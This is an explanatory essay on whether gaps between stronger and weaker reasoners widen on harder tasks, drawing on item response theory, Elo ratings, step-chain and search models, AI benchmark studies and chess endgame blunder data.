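# How the advantage of greater intelligence changes with task difficulty and specialization

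## What ability, difficulty and a gap between reasoners mean

Some people and computer programs reason better than others, but the size of their advantage varies from task to task. A mathematician and a ten-year-old will both get 7 + 5 right, but only the mathematician has much chance of proving a theorem in topology, and both will fail on a problem that no one has yet been able to solve. Researchers in psychology, education, games and artificial intelligence have repeatedly asked whether the gaps between stronger and weaker reasoners widen on harder tasks. They have also asked whether knowledge of a field makes up for lower general ability, so that a slower thinker who knows the subject does as well as a quicker one who is new to it.

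In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, a study of mistakes in chess, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) ask whether skill helps most in difficult decisions, where a player needs it most, or in easy ones, where there is the most room to use it. Both answers seem plausible. The question is hard to settle partly because "ability", "difficulty" and "gap" each have more than one meaning, and the answer can change with the meaning.

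### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardized tests, puts people and questions on the same scale. A question's difficulty is the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. An S-shaped function, the logistic curve, then gives the chance of success for everyone else:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

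Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. With a set to 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty, 88% for someone two units above, and 27% for someone one unit below. When a is large, the curve is nearly a step. When a is near zero, ability hardly matters and everyone succeeds about 50% of the time. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference θ − b, so the scale has no natural zero.

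Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measured large language models in a similar way. They graded 16,108 test questions on how much each one demands of 18 capabilities and kinds of knowledge, in levels from 0 to "5 or above", and defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the test's level-5 questions would have lowered that score to below 40% but left the ability estimate at 4.3. Ability is meant to describe the reasoner alone, so it should not change with the mix of questions as a raw score does.

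In a game like chess the opponent's strength takes the place of difficulty. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, is a number estimated from game results. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 100-point lead gives 0.64, a 400-point lead 0.91 and an 800-point lead 0.99. This is the logistic curve again in other units: one unit on the earlier scale, with a at 1, is about 174 Elo points. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so it goes from 10 to 1 at 400 points to 100 to 1 at 800. Yet the second 400 points add only 0.08 to the expected score. Anyone who looked at results alone would think the stronger player had almost stopped improving.

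A single scale is a simplification that works better in some domains than in others. Anderson and colleagues remark that one number predicts chess results very well. A single scale is more doubtful for AI models. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is always an inference about capability, which depends on a theory that evaluators seldom state. Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. Rewording a question can also shift a model's performance systematically, whereas the theory assumes that errors are random. Averaging across abilities can hide a weakness too. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average is well above the task's, but it will probably fail because the task demands a 4 on the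 second scale, where the system has a 2.

### Four ways to measure a gap

Two success rates can be compared in several ways, even when both are known exactly. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the example of a test taken by a stronger and a weaker group. At a high pass mark, 80% of the stronger group and 63% of the weaker group pass. At a lower pass mark, 95% and 87% pass. The arithmetic is the same for two individual reasoners with those success rates.

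| Measure | Definition | Harder version (80% and 63%) | Easier version (95% and 87%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point gap | stronger success rate minus weaker | 17 points | 8 points |
| Success ratio | stronger success rate ÷ weaker | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Error ratio | weaker error rate ÷ stronger | 1.85 | 2.60 |
| Odds ratio | stronger odds of success ÷ weaker | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Odds are successes per failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. The gap is wider on the harder version when measured by the point gap or the success ratio, but narrower when measured by the error ratio or the odds ratio. Everyone's ability is the same in both columns. Scanlan assumes bell-shaped score distributions, which puts the groups about half a standard deviation apart in both cases, and changes only the pass mark.

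In real data too, as an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between two groups' rates of suffering it tends to grow, and the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of white American women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0%, and the share of Hispanic women from 45.2% to 60.2%. The ratio between the groups' rates of having a mammogram fell from 1.17 to 1.13, while the ratio between their rates of going without one rose from 1.16 to 1.24. Experts at the US National Center for Health Statistics noticed the conflict and recommended that everyone report ratios of the bad outcome. Scanlan objects that this merely swaps one flawed measure for another, and he has a point, because a convention can make reports consistent without showing whether the groups have moved apart.

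Psychologists met this problem earlier when studying interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The claim that the gap grows with difficulty describes an interaction. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) took a made-up memory experiment in which one group's recall drops further than another's over the same delay. He then drew four curves that might connect the quality of a memory with the chance of recalling it. On two of them, the group with the larger drop forgets faster. On another, the groups forget at the same rate, and on the last, the order reverses. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use a more everyday example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

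The only pattern that remains under every such stretching of the scale is a crossover, in which the weaker reasoner does better on some class of tasks. If the gap only grows or shrinks, there is always another scale on which it stays constant.

The choice of measure depends on its purpose. Loftus held that a success rate is interesting only for what it reflects about a hidden quantity, such as the strength of a memory. That seems right for a theory of memory, but it is too strict for most practical purposes. A hospital that compares two surgeons cares about deaths, so it should look at errors. A company that needs one breakthrough from a thousand attempts should look at the success ratio, even if both success rates are tiny. The odds ratio has the advantage that, under the logistic curve with equal discrimination across tasks, it depends only on the lead in ability and not on the difficulty.

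### Difficulty as failure and difficulty as content

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that the item response definition of difficulty is awkward because it depends on data about who answered correctly. So does the simpler measure that teachers use, the share of a class that gets a question right. Both can be called failure-based difficulty. Task-based difficulty instead comes from something in the task, such as the number of steps in a solution or the number of wrong options.

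Chess is a clear example of task-based difficulty. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for positions with six or fewer pieces, so Anderson and colleagues could identify which moves give up a win or a draw. They defined a position's "blunder potential" as the number of these blunders divided by the number of legal moves. A position with ten legal moves, nine of them blunders, has a blunder potential of 0.9 whether a beginner or a world champion is playing. Zhou and colleagues do something similar for language by grading each question against written descriptions of what it demands, without looking at who got it right.

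When difficulty is defined by failure, it is true by definition that reasoners on the whole do worse on harder questions. Less obviously, this definition can also create misleading gaps between reasoners. Suppose two equally able reasoners each answer half of 100 similar questions correctly, with independent luck, and we label as "hard" the 50 that the first one missed. On those questions the first reasoner scores 0% and the second about 50%, so the labelling alone creates a gap of about 50 points. Developers who pick questions because today's AI models fail them, and then report that people far outscore those models on hard questions, have created part of that gap through their selection.

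*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a discussion of how to write test tasks for AI, calls it naive to define a hard task as one that models can't do. Models fail some tasks because the instructions leave out something the author thought obvious. They fail others because the task contains a bug, and fixing it can turn a very hard task into a very easy one.

*DARE* (2026), which predicts how hard software repair tasks will be for AI agents, measures difficulty by the agents' failure rates and warns that the resulting levels describe a particular population of agents. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the difficulty rankings from two periods of submissions agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.92), although the agents had improved in between. At least in this field, then, a change of solvers shifts the level of difficulty much more than the order of the tasks, so it does less damage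 to uses that need only the order. A simple safeguard is to estimate difficulty from one set of solvers and measure the gap between others.

Task-based difficulty avoids the circularity, but it may not match what reasoners find hard. Romero and colleagues compared written demand levels with estimates of how many people worldwide would succeed. The levels explained 98% of the variation in average difficulty from level to level for abstraction, but 12% for atypicality, meaning how unusual a question is. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) raises a second problem, about units. If a task has a difficulty of 8 on a logarithmic scale of computing steps, it is unclear what a difficulty of 0.3, measured as a failure rate, would mean for one of its instances.

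Some changes to a task raise its failure rate without requiring deeper thought. Zhou and colleagues mention a question made of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. Someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent slips, gets the whole question right only 60% of the time, though no single sum has become harder. Adding wrong options to a multiple-choice question also raises the failure rate, because lucky guesses become rarer. The failure rate depends on the scoring rule too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that a task can be hard in a single attempt and much easier in several; with a 20% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Still, a claim that gaps widen with the number of steps or wrong options has a clear advantage over a claim about failure-based difficulty, because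 the data could have contradicted the first claim.

### General ability and knowledge of a field

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. General cognitive ability, often called general intelligence, is what these tests measure in common. Domain knowledge is the facts, recurring patterns and methods a person has learned in one field. In experiments, researchers often use working memory capacity, the amount a person can hold and manipulate in mind at once, as a narrower substitute for general ability. Working memory capacity correlates strongly with reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but the two are not identical.

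The distinction carries over to AI to some extent. Zhou and colleagues scored knowledge and reasoning on separate scales. They found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning scores were higher in models that work through a long chain of steps before answering.

In *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance*, Hahn and Kellogg (2018) describe three possible accounts of how ability and knowledge combine, taken from earlier work by the psychologists David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald. Under independent effects, ability helps a novice and an expert by the same amount. Under compensation, ability helps less as knowledge grows, perhaps because an expert recognizes what a novice must work out. Under mutual reinforcement, which psychologists also call "rich-get-richer", ability helps experts most, because able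 people get more out of what they know. Experiments give some support to independent effects in poker, compensation in geological mapping, and mutual reinforcement in memory for a baseball broadcast.

Compensation in this technical sense is narrower than the everyday idea that knowledge makes up for lower ability. Suppose that less able novices succeed 50% of the time and more able novices 60%, while less able experts succeed 85% of the time and more able experts 95%. The less able experts succeed far more often than the more able novices, so knowledge has more than made up for lower ability in the everyday sense. Whether there is compensation in the technical sense depends on how the gap between more and less able people is measured. The gap is 10 percentage points in both groups, which looks like independent effects. The ratio of success rates falls from 1.20 among novices to 1.12 among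 experts, which looks like compensation. The odds ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.4, which looks like mutual reinforcement.

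## What mathematical models predict about gaps on harder tasks

A mathematical model of a task gives each reasoner's success rate at every level of difficulty, and the four measures of the gap can be calculated from those rates. "Harder" can mean that a question demands more ability, that a job has more steps, all of which must go right, or that a puzzle has more options to search through. Simple models of all three cases predict only a small point gap on very easy tasks. On very hard tasks their predictions differ, by a factor of about a thousand in some measures.

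### Single questions

The simplest item response model gives every question a discrimination of 1, so that questions differ only in difficulty. Researchers now fit it to the scores of AI models, as Sun, Yu and colleagues do in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026). Under the logistic formula, a reasoner of ability θ has odds of success of $e^{\theta-b}$ on a question of difficulty b. Dividing the stronger reasoner's odds by the weaker one's gives

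$$\frac{e^{\theta_1-b}}{e^{\theta_2-b}} = e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$$

The difficulty cancels, so the odds ratio is the same on every question. The other three measures change with difficulty. Suppose the stronger reasoner has an ability of 2 and the weaker one an ability of 0, a lead of about 350 Elo points.

| Difficulty | Stronger succeeds | Weaker succeeds | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
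|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 | 1.04 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 7.4 |

The point gap is largest when the difficulty lies midway between the two abilities. It shrinks towards zero as questions get easier or harder, because both reasoners get nearly all very easy questions right and nearly all very hard ones wrong. As questions get harder, the success ratio rises from nearly 1 towards a limit of 7.4, while the error ratio falls from 7.4 towards 1. The claim that gaps widen on harder questions is therefore right for success ratios, wrong for error ratios, and right for point gaps only up to the midpoint.

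With a much larger lead, the point gap forms a plateau instead of a peak. If the abilities are 10 and 0, the gap is at least 88 points at every difficulty from 2 to 8. Making the task harder within that range changes the gap little, because the stronger reasoner usually succeeds and the weaker one usually fails.

The difference between two overall test scores is the average of these gaps across the test's questions, so it depends on how difficult those questions are. With abilities of 2 and 0 again, a test of 90 questions at difficulty −3 and 10 at difficulty 1 would show a gap of about 8 points. With the proportions swapped, the gap would be 42 points. Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only over a range of difficulty in which the test has no questions, repeating the test any number of times will not reveal the improvement.

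The constant odds ratio is a property of the logistic curve, and other curves fit ordinary test data about as well. Some test theorists use the cumulative bell curve. When suitably scaled, this curve never differs from the logistic curve by more than about one percentage point. But at difficulty 5 it puts the two success rates at 3.9% and 0.17%, a ratio of 24 instead of the logistic curve's 7.1. Predictions about gaps on extremely hard questions therefore depend largely on the choice of curve, and researchers would need a great many answers to such questions to show which curve is right.

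Even in the logistic model, the gap in odds widens with difficulty if harder questions discriminate more sharply. When questions differ in their discrimination a, the odds ratio is $e^{a(\theta_1-\theta_2)}$, so a lead of 2 gives an odds ratio of 2.7 where a is 0.5, 7.4 where a is 1 and 55 where a is 2. If a is 0.5 at difficulty −3 and 2 at difficulty 5, the success ratio rises from 1.13 on the easy question to 54 on the hard one. The gap in percentage points still falls from 11 to 0.2, because both reasoners fail the hard question almost every time.

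*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme of unlimited discrimination, where a reasoner solves every task below its ability and none above it. The gap between two reasoners is then 100 points on tasks whose difficulty lies between their abilities and zero on all others. The formula does not determine whether hard tasks discriminate more sharply than easy ones. One reason to expect that they do is that many hard tasks are long.

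### Chains of steps

Each step of a long calculation or a large software project may be easy, but one uncorrected slip can spoil the result. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability $p$ and all must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. A weaker reasoner with a reliability of 0.99 per step therefore completes the task with probability $0.99^n$, and a stronger one with a reliability of 0.999 completes it with probability $0.999^n$.

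| Steps | Weaker succeeds | Stronger succeeds | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.09 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 54 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 37 | 8,500 | 1.6 | 13,500 |

A test made of single steps would barely separate these two, since their success rates differ by less than a percentage point. Over 1,000 steps, one succeeds more than a third of the time and the other almost never. The gap in percentage points eventually shrinks again, and by 10,000 steps both nearly always fail. But the ratio of their success rates grows without limit, multiplying by 8,500 with every further 1,000 steps. The odds ratio also grows without limit, so adding steps has an effect like raising the discrimination.

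Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length of task a reasoner can complete with a given success rate s. This length is $\ln s/\ln p$ steps, where p is the reliability of each step. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at a reliability of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The illusion in the title is that going from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% looks like slowing progress on a single-step test, although each gain halves the error rate and so roughly doubles the length of task the reasoner can complete.

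Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a continuous version of the model, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The predicted success rate therefore doesn't depend on how the task is divided into steps. Doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Tasks that an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete 50% of the time, and tasks it can complete 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long. These ratios are the same for every reasoner, so if one reasoner can handle tasks ten times as long as another can at a 50% success rate, it can also handle tasks ten times as long at 99%.

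These predictions assume that each step has the same chance of success regardless of what came before, and that nobody repairs a mistake. If errors cluster in a few attempts, long tasks succeed more often than the formula suggests. For example, a reasoner that misreads the instructions in 1% of attempts and otherwise performs every step perfectly succeeds 99% of the time, whether the task has 10 steps or 1,000. Long tasks succeed less often than the formula suggests when one error makes others more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this pattern in language models, which are more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier ones.

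Long tasks also differ from one another in how risky their steps are. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies a classical result from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Averaging over tasks with different constant failure rates gives a curve that falls much more slowly than $p^n$. In the simplest case, where the failure rates themselves follow an exponential distribution, the average success rate on tasks of n steps is

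$$\frac{h}{h+n}$$

where h is the length at which the average is 50%. Let h be 69 for the weaker reasoner and 693 for the stronger one, to match the chain above. At 1,000 steps they now succeed on 6.5% and 41% of tasks, a ratio of 6.3 where the plain chain gave 8,500. The weaker reasoner gets its successes from the long tasks whose steps happen to be safe. The odds ratio is 10 at every length, exactly as in the item response model with the logarithm of length as the difficulty. So the explosive growth in the table above applies to individual tasks with equally risky steps, and a varied collection of long tasks may show nothing like it.

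If two reasoners are equally good at catching and fixing their own errors, the gap between them moves to longer tasks but doesn't disappear. A weaker reasoner that fixes nine in ten of its errors before they do harm raises its effective reliability per step from 0.99 to 0.999, which matches a stronger reasoner that never checks its work. If both fix nine in ten, their effective reliabilities are 0.999 and 0.9999, and they succeed on 1,000-step tasks 37% and 90% of the time, the same rates they had on 100-step tasks without checking.

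A reasoner that can't spot its own errors can still outvote them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a program ask a language model for the same step repeatedly until one answer was m votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^m}{p^m+(1-p)^m}$$

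Voting thus raises the odds of success on each step to the power m. At a reliability of 0.99 and a margin of three votes, odds of 99 to 1 become about 970,000 to 1, and each step takes just over three answers. The weaker reasoner's success rate over 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 99.9%, far above the 37% of a stronger reasoner that answers each step once. If both vote, the point gap shrinks to 0.1 points. But the error ratio rises from 1.6 to about 1,000, which would matter to someone running the process a million times.

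The vote margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of model calls for an s-step task grows as s log s. Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got every move right with a margin of three votes. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce only the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from faulty reasoning.

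The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, each step was tiny, and the errors were close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Voting doesn't help a reasoner that misunderstands a step, because it will keep giving the same wrong answer. Voting can also widen the gap between two reasoners. If they get a hard step right 60% and 40% of the time, and each gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes changes those rates to 77% and 23%.

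Some tasks reverse the rule of the chain because they need only one success among many attempts. Chemists who screen compounds for a drug need only one that works, provided they can recognize it. If the stronger reasoner has a 10% chance per attempt and the weaker has 1%, ten attempts give success rates of 65% and 10%, and a hundred give nearly 100% and 63%. From one attempt to a hundred, the success ratio falls from 10 to 1.6, while the error ratio rises from 1.1 to almost 14,000. Extra attempts therefore let a weaker reasoner catch up in successes, as long as failures have only minor consequences.

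### Search through branching options

In planning, proof and many games, the difficulty lies in choosing among sequences of actions. With b options at each of d steps, there are $b^d$ sequences. A reasoner that can check C of them can look ahead $\log C/\log b$ steps, and one with k times the computing power gains only

$$\frac{\log k}{\log b}$$

further steps. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, use the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn. Looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes 1,000,000, so a hundredfold increase in power buys two turns. With more options the return is worse. Each player has 20 possible first moves in chess and about 360 in Go. At those rates, a thousand times the computing power adds 2.3 turns of depth in chess and 1.2 in Go.

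Suppose that exactly one sequence of steps solves a puzzle with ten options per step. The weaker reasoner has time to check a million sequences in random order, and the stronger one a billion. If the solution has six steps, both always find it. At nine steps, the stronger reasoner still always finds it, but the weaker one finds it only 0.1% of the time. At twelve steps, their success rates are 0.1% and 0.0001%. A thousandfold advantage in resources produces a gap of nearly 100 percentage points on puzzles of eight or nine steps, but almost no gap on puzzles of six or twelve. The ratio of their success rates reaches 1,000 at nine steps and stays there for longer puzzles.

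Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds this relationship into a difficulty scale for problems such as finding the rule behind a sequence. A problem's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, given the problem, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to run it. Each additional bit doubles the search effort. A searcher given a thousand times the computing power can therefore solve problems about 10 bits harder, whether its previous limit was 20 bits or 200. Unlike failure rates, such a scale could rate a problem before anyone had solved it.

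A small advantage in depth can still win games. Thompson and colleagues compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. In Go, the gain was 246 points. A program with a lead of that size has an expected score of about 0.80 per game against the slower one. Newer chess programs also had better algorithms, so some of the chess gain probably came from those instead. In weather forecasting, where small errors in the starting data grow quickly, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate.

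*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it holds one trained chess program fixed and varies the amount of search. The program had a rating of 1,658 when it played its first choice without searching. With 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 searches per move, its rating was 2,456, 2,925, 3,114 and 3,251. Successive tenfold increases in search added 469, 189 and 137 points. The gains may have shrunk partly because the program ran several branches at a time in its deepest searches, which can lower their quality. Even so, assuming a constant gain for every tenfold increase looks optimistic at high levels of play.

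The logarithm applies to extra computing power used with the same search method. Better judgement about which options to consider reduces b, which helps far more. With a million evaluations, a reasoner that considers all ten options at each step looks six steps ahead. One that can safely narrow them to three looks more than twelve steps ahead, and the first reasoner would need a million times its computing power to reach even twelve. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a general form of this for problems where a program can check any proposed solution. If past experience contains D bits of information about the solution, it can speed up the search by a factor of up to $2^D$, or about a million for twenty bits.

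Braun also trained a smaller network, with about a thirteenth as many parameters, to imitate the program's original one. At 100,000 searches per move, the small network had a rating of 2,873, slightly below the 2,925 that the large one reached with 1,000. A hundred times as much search therefore roughly made up for the small network's poorer judgement, though the margins of error overlap and each search takes less computation in a smaller network. The exponential growth of search is a good reason to think that raw speed extends reach only a little, but a weak reason to think the same of intelligence, because much of what people call intelligence consists in not having to look at most of the options.

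### Ceilings and chance

A child can learn to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly. The game is a draw when both players play correctly, so such a child averages at least 0.5 against any opponent, counting a draw as half a point. If the child makes a mistake in one game out of ten and a flawless opponent always exploits it, the opponent averages 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. A more able opponent could not increase that lead.

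At a ceiling, neither reasoner makes errors, so no measure can detect a difference between them. Easy questions in the item response model are not at a ceiling, because the weaker reasoner still makes up to seven times as many errors even though the point gap is small. Chess has no ceiling within reach of human players, but strong programs may be getting close to one. A better player has more difficulty showing an advantage when more games end in draws. Braun's program drew 24 of 100 games against a roughly equal opponent when it played without search, and 56 of 100 against another near-equal when it used 100,000 searches per move.

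Chance can remove a gap entirely. Every ticket in a lottery draw has the same probability of winning, and a clever buyer can at most pick unpopular numbers to share a jackpot with fewer people. Most tasks mix chance with skill, and the effect on the gap depends on whether luck helps or hurts. On four-option questions, for example, even someone who knows nothing can guess correctly 25% of the time. With guessing, the earlier reasoners with abilities of 2 and 0 have success rates of 28.6% and 25.5% at difficulty 5. The success ratio falls from 7.1 to 1.12 and the odds ratio from 7.4 to 1.17, but the error ratio does not change. Hard multiple-choice questions can therefore nearly hide a large difference in ability.

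Bad luck has a mirror-image effect. Suppose that 40% of attempts fail for reasons beyond anyone's control, as when a recession ruins a sound business plan. At difficulty −3, the success rates become 59.6% and 57.2%. The error ratio falls from 7.1 to 1.06, and the success ratio doesn't change. In such a field, it is hard to tell good decision makers from bad ones by their failures, even if the bad ones make seven times as many avoidable errors.

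Games that mix skill and luck show how large this effect can be. The economists Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler treat a wide spread in players' Elo ratings as a sign that skill matters. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports that, by this measure, poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin tosses decided 75% of the games. In that version of chess, a player with a 400-point rating lead would have an expected score of 0.60 instead of 0.91. In ordinary chess, a 72-point lead gives an expected score of 0.60. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) also puts chess at the top of its scale, with rummy and ludo well below it and Teen Patti, an Indian betting card game, lower still.

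The spread of ratings is an imperfect guide to luck, however. Careful adults would all have nearly the same rating at noughts and crosses, which involves no chance. Repeated play helps to show whether luck is hiding a difference in skill or the players have reached a ceiling. Luck can hide a modest advantage in a single game, but a player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, has about a 97% chance of being ahead after a hundred. More play would not favour either of two players at a ceiling, or either of two people buying lottery tickets.

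### Effects by task property

The table gives the effect of increasing each property while both reasoners' abilities stay the same.

| Task property | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, with equal discrimination | widens, then narrows | widens up to a limit | narrows | unchanged |
| Discrimination, with difficulty between the two abilities | widens | widens | widens | widens |
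| Number of equally risky steps that must all succeed | widens, then narrows | widens without limit | narrows | widens without limit |
| Number of attempts, when one success is enough | widens, then narrows | narrows | widens without limit | widens without limit |
| Depth of search, with fixed computing power | widens, then narrows | widens up to the ratio of computing power | narrows once both can fail | narrows once both can fail |
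| Lucky guesses | narrows | narrows | unchanged | narrows |
| Unavoidable failures | narrows | unchanged | narrows | narrows |
| Share of games that a coin toss decides | narrows | narrows | narrows | narrows |

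## Errors by weak and strong players in chess and other board games

Chess endgames allow an unusually direct test of how the gap between weak and strong players changes with difficulty. Millions of people of known strength have played them, and computers have calculated the correct moves for positions with six or fewer pieces. Anderson and colleagues could therefore count how often players of each rating blundered by giving up a win or a draw.

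The dataset contains 24.6 million decisions from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play each other online, and 880,000 from top international tournaments. It excludes positions that were already lost, because no move there could make the outcome worse. Most amateurs have Elo ratings between 1000 and 2000, and players above about 2500 are among the best in the world.

### Skill and the share of bad moves

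In both groups, players blundered more often in positions with a higher blunder potential, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. Higher-rated players blundered less at every blunder potential. On a logarithmic scale, the curves of blunder rate against rating were almost parallel for safe and dangerous positions, which means that a given rise in rating cut blunders by about the same proportion in both. If a stronger player made half as many blunders as a weaker one, the gap between them would be 1 percentage point where the weaker player blunders 2% of the time, and 10 points where the weaker player blunders 20% of the time.

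The difficulty of a position affected how often players made errors more than their skill did. At any given blunder potential, online players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 did in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700 made more errors at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 made at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues fitted the blunder rates with a simple formula. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. With a blunder potential of β, the probability of a blunder is

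$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

Dividing this by the probability of a sound move gives the odds of a blunder:

$$\frac{P(\text{blunder})}{1-P(\text{blunder})} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Someone who moves at random has odds of β/(1 − β), so skill divides the random player's odds by c. This is an item response model with a discrimination of 1, in which ability is ln c and difficulty is ln(β/(1 − β)). The best fit was a c of about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these results:

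| Blunder potential | Amateurs blunder | Tournament players blunder | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 1.01 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.02 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 5.3 | 1.06 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 11 | 1.13 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% | 29 | 1.47 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The point gap grows almost fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom one, while the error ratio falls by about a third. Under the formula, the point gap starts to shrink only above a blunder potential of about 0.975, where 39 of 40 legal moves are blunders. Few endgame positions are that dangerous, so nearly all the data fall in the range where the point gap widens with difficulty.

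The formula and the parallel curves don't quite agree, because parallel curves imply a constant error ratio and the formula implies a constant odds ratio. The two are almost the same when blunders are rare, but they differ in the most dangerous positions. If one player blunders 37.5% of the time, a player with half the odds of blundering would do so 23% of the time, so the error ratio is 1.6, compared with nearly 2 when blunders are rare. Anderson and colleagues offer the formula as a rough description of the averages, and it seems right to treat it as one.

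The difference between the two values of c also reflects time limits, not just skill. The online players had three minutes each for a whole game. Tournament players normally have far longer, though the tournament records contain no times for individual moves. Some of the sevenfold difference in odds therefore comes from the difference in thinking time. Comparing online players of different ratings isolates skill better, because all of them had the same three minutes.

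Players' ratings were poor predictors of blunders on single moves. In a sample in which half the moves were blunders, a program given only the two players' ratings identified the blunders with 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A program given only the blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders, reached 73%. Yet someone rated 1800 has an expected score of 0.97 against someone rated 1200, because a game consists of dozens of decisions and a small advantage in each adds up. Ratings predicted blunders better when the position was held fixed, with an average accuracy of 62% across 25 positions that each had more than 500 recorded blunders.

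### Long wins and positions where skill fails

Blunder potential ignores how far ahead a player must look to tell a good move from a bad one. In *Complexity and Choice*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) measured difficulty by the number of moves needed to force checkmate against the best defence. They examined 227 million endgame decisions by nearly 250,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. Players had at least one winning move in every position but failed to choose one in about 6% of cases. Players with titles such as grandmaster made far fewer of these mistakes than untitled players when even the shortest win was long, but the difference was small when a quick win was available.

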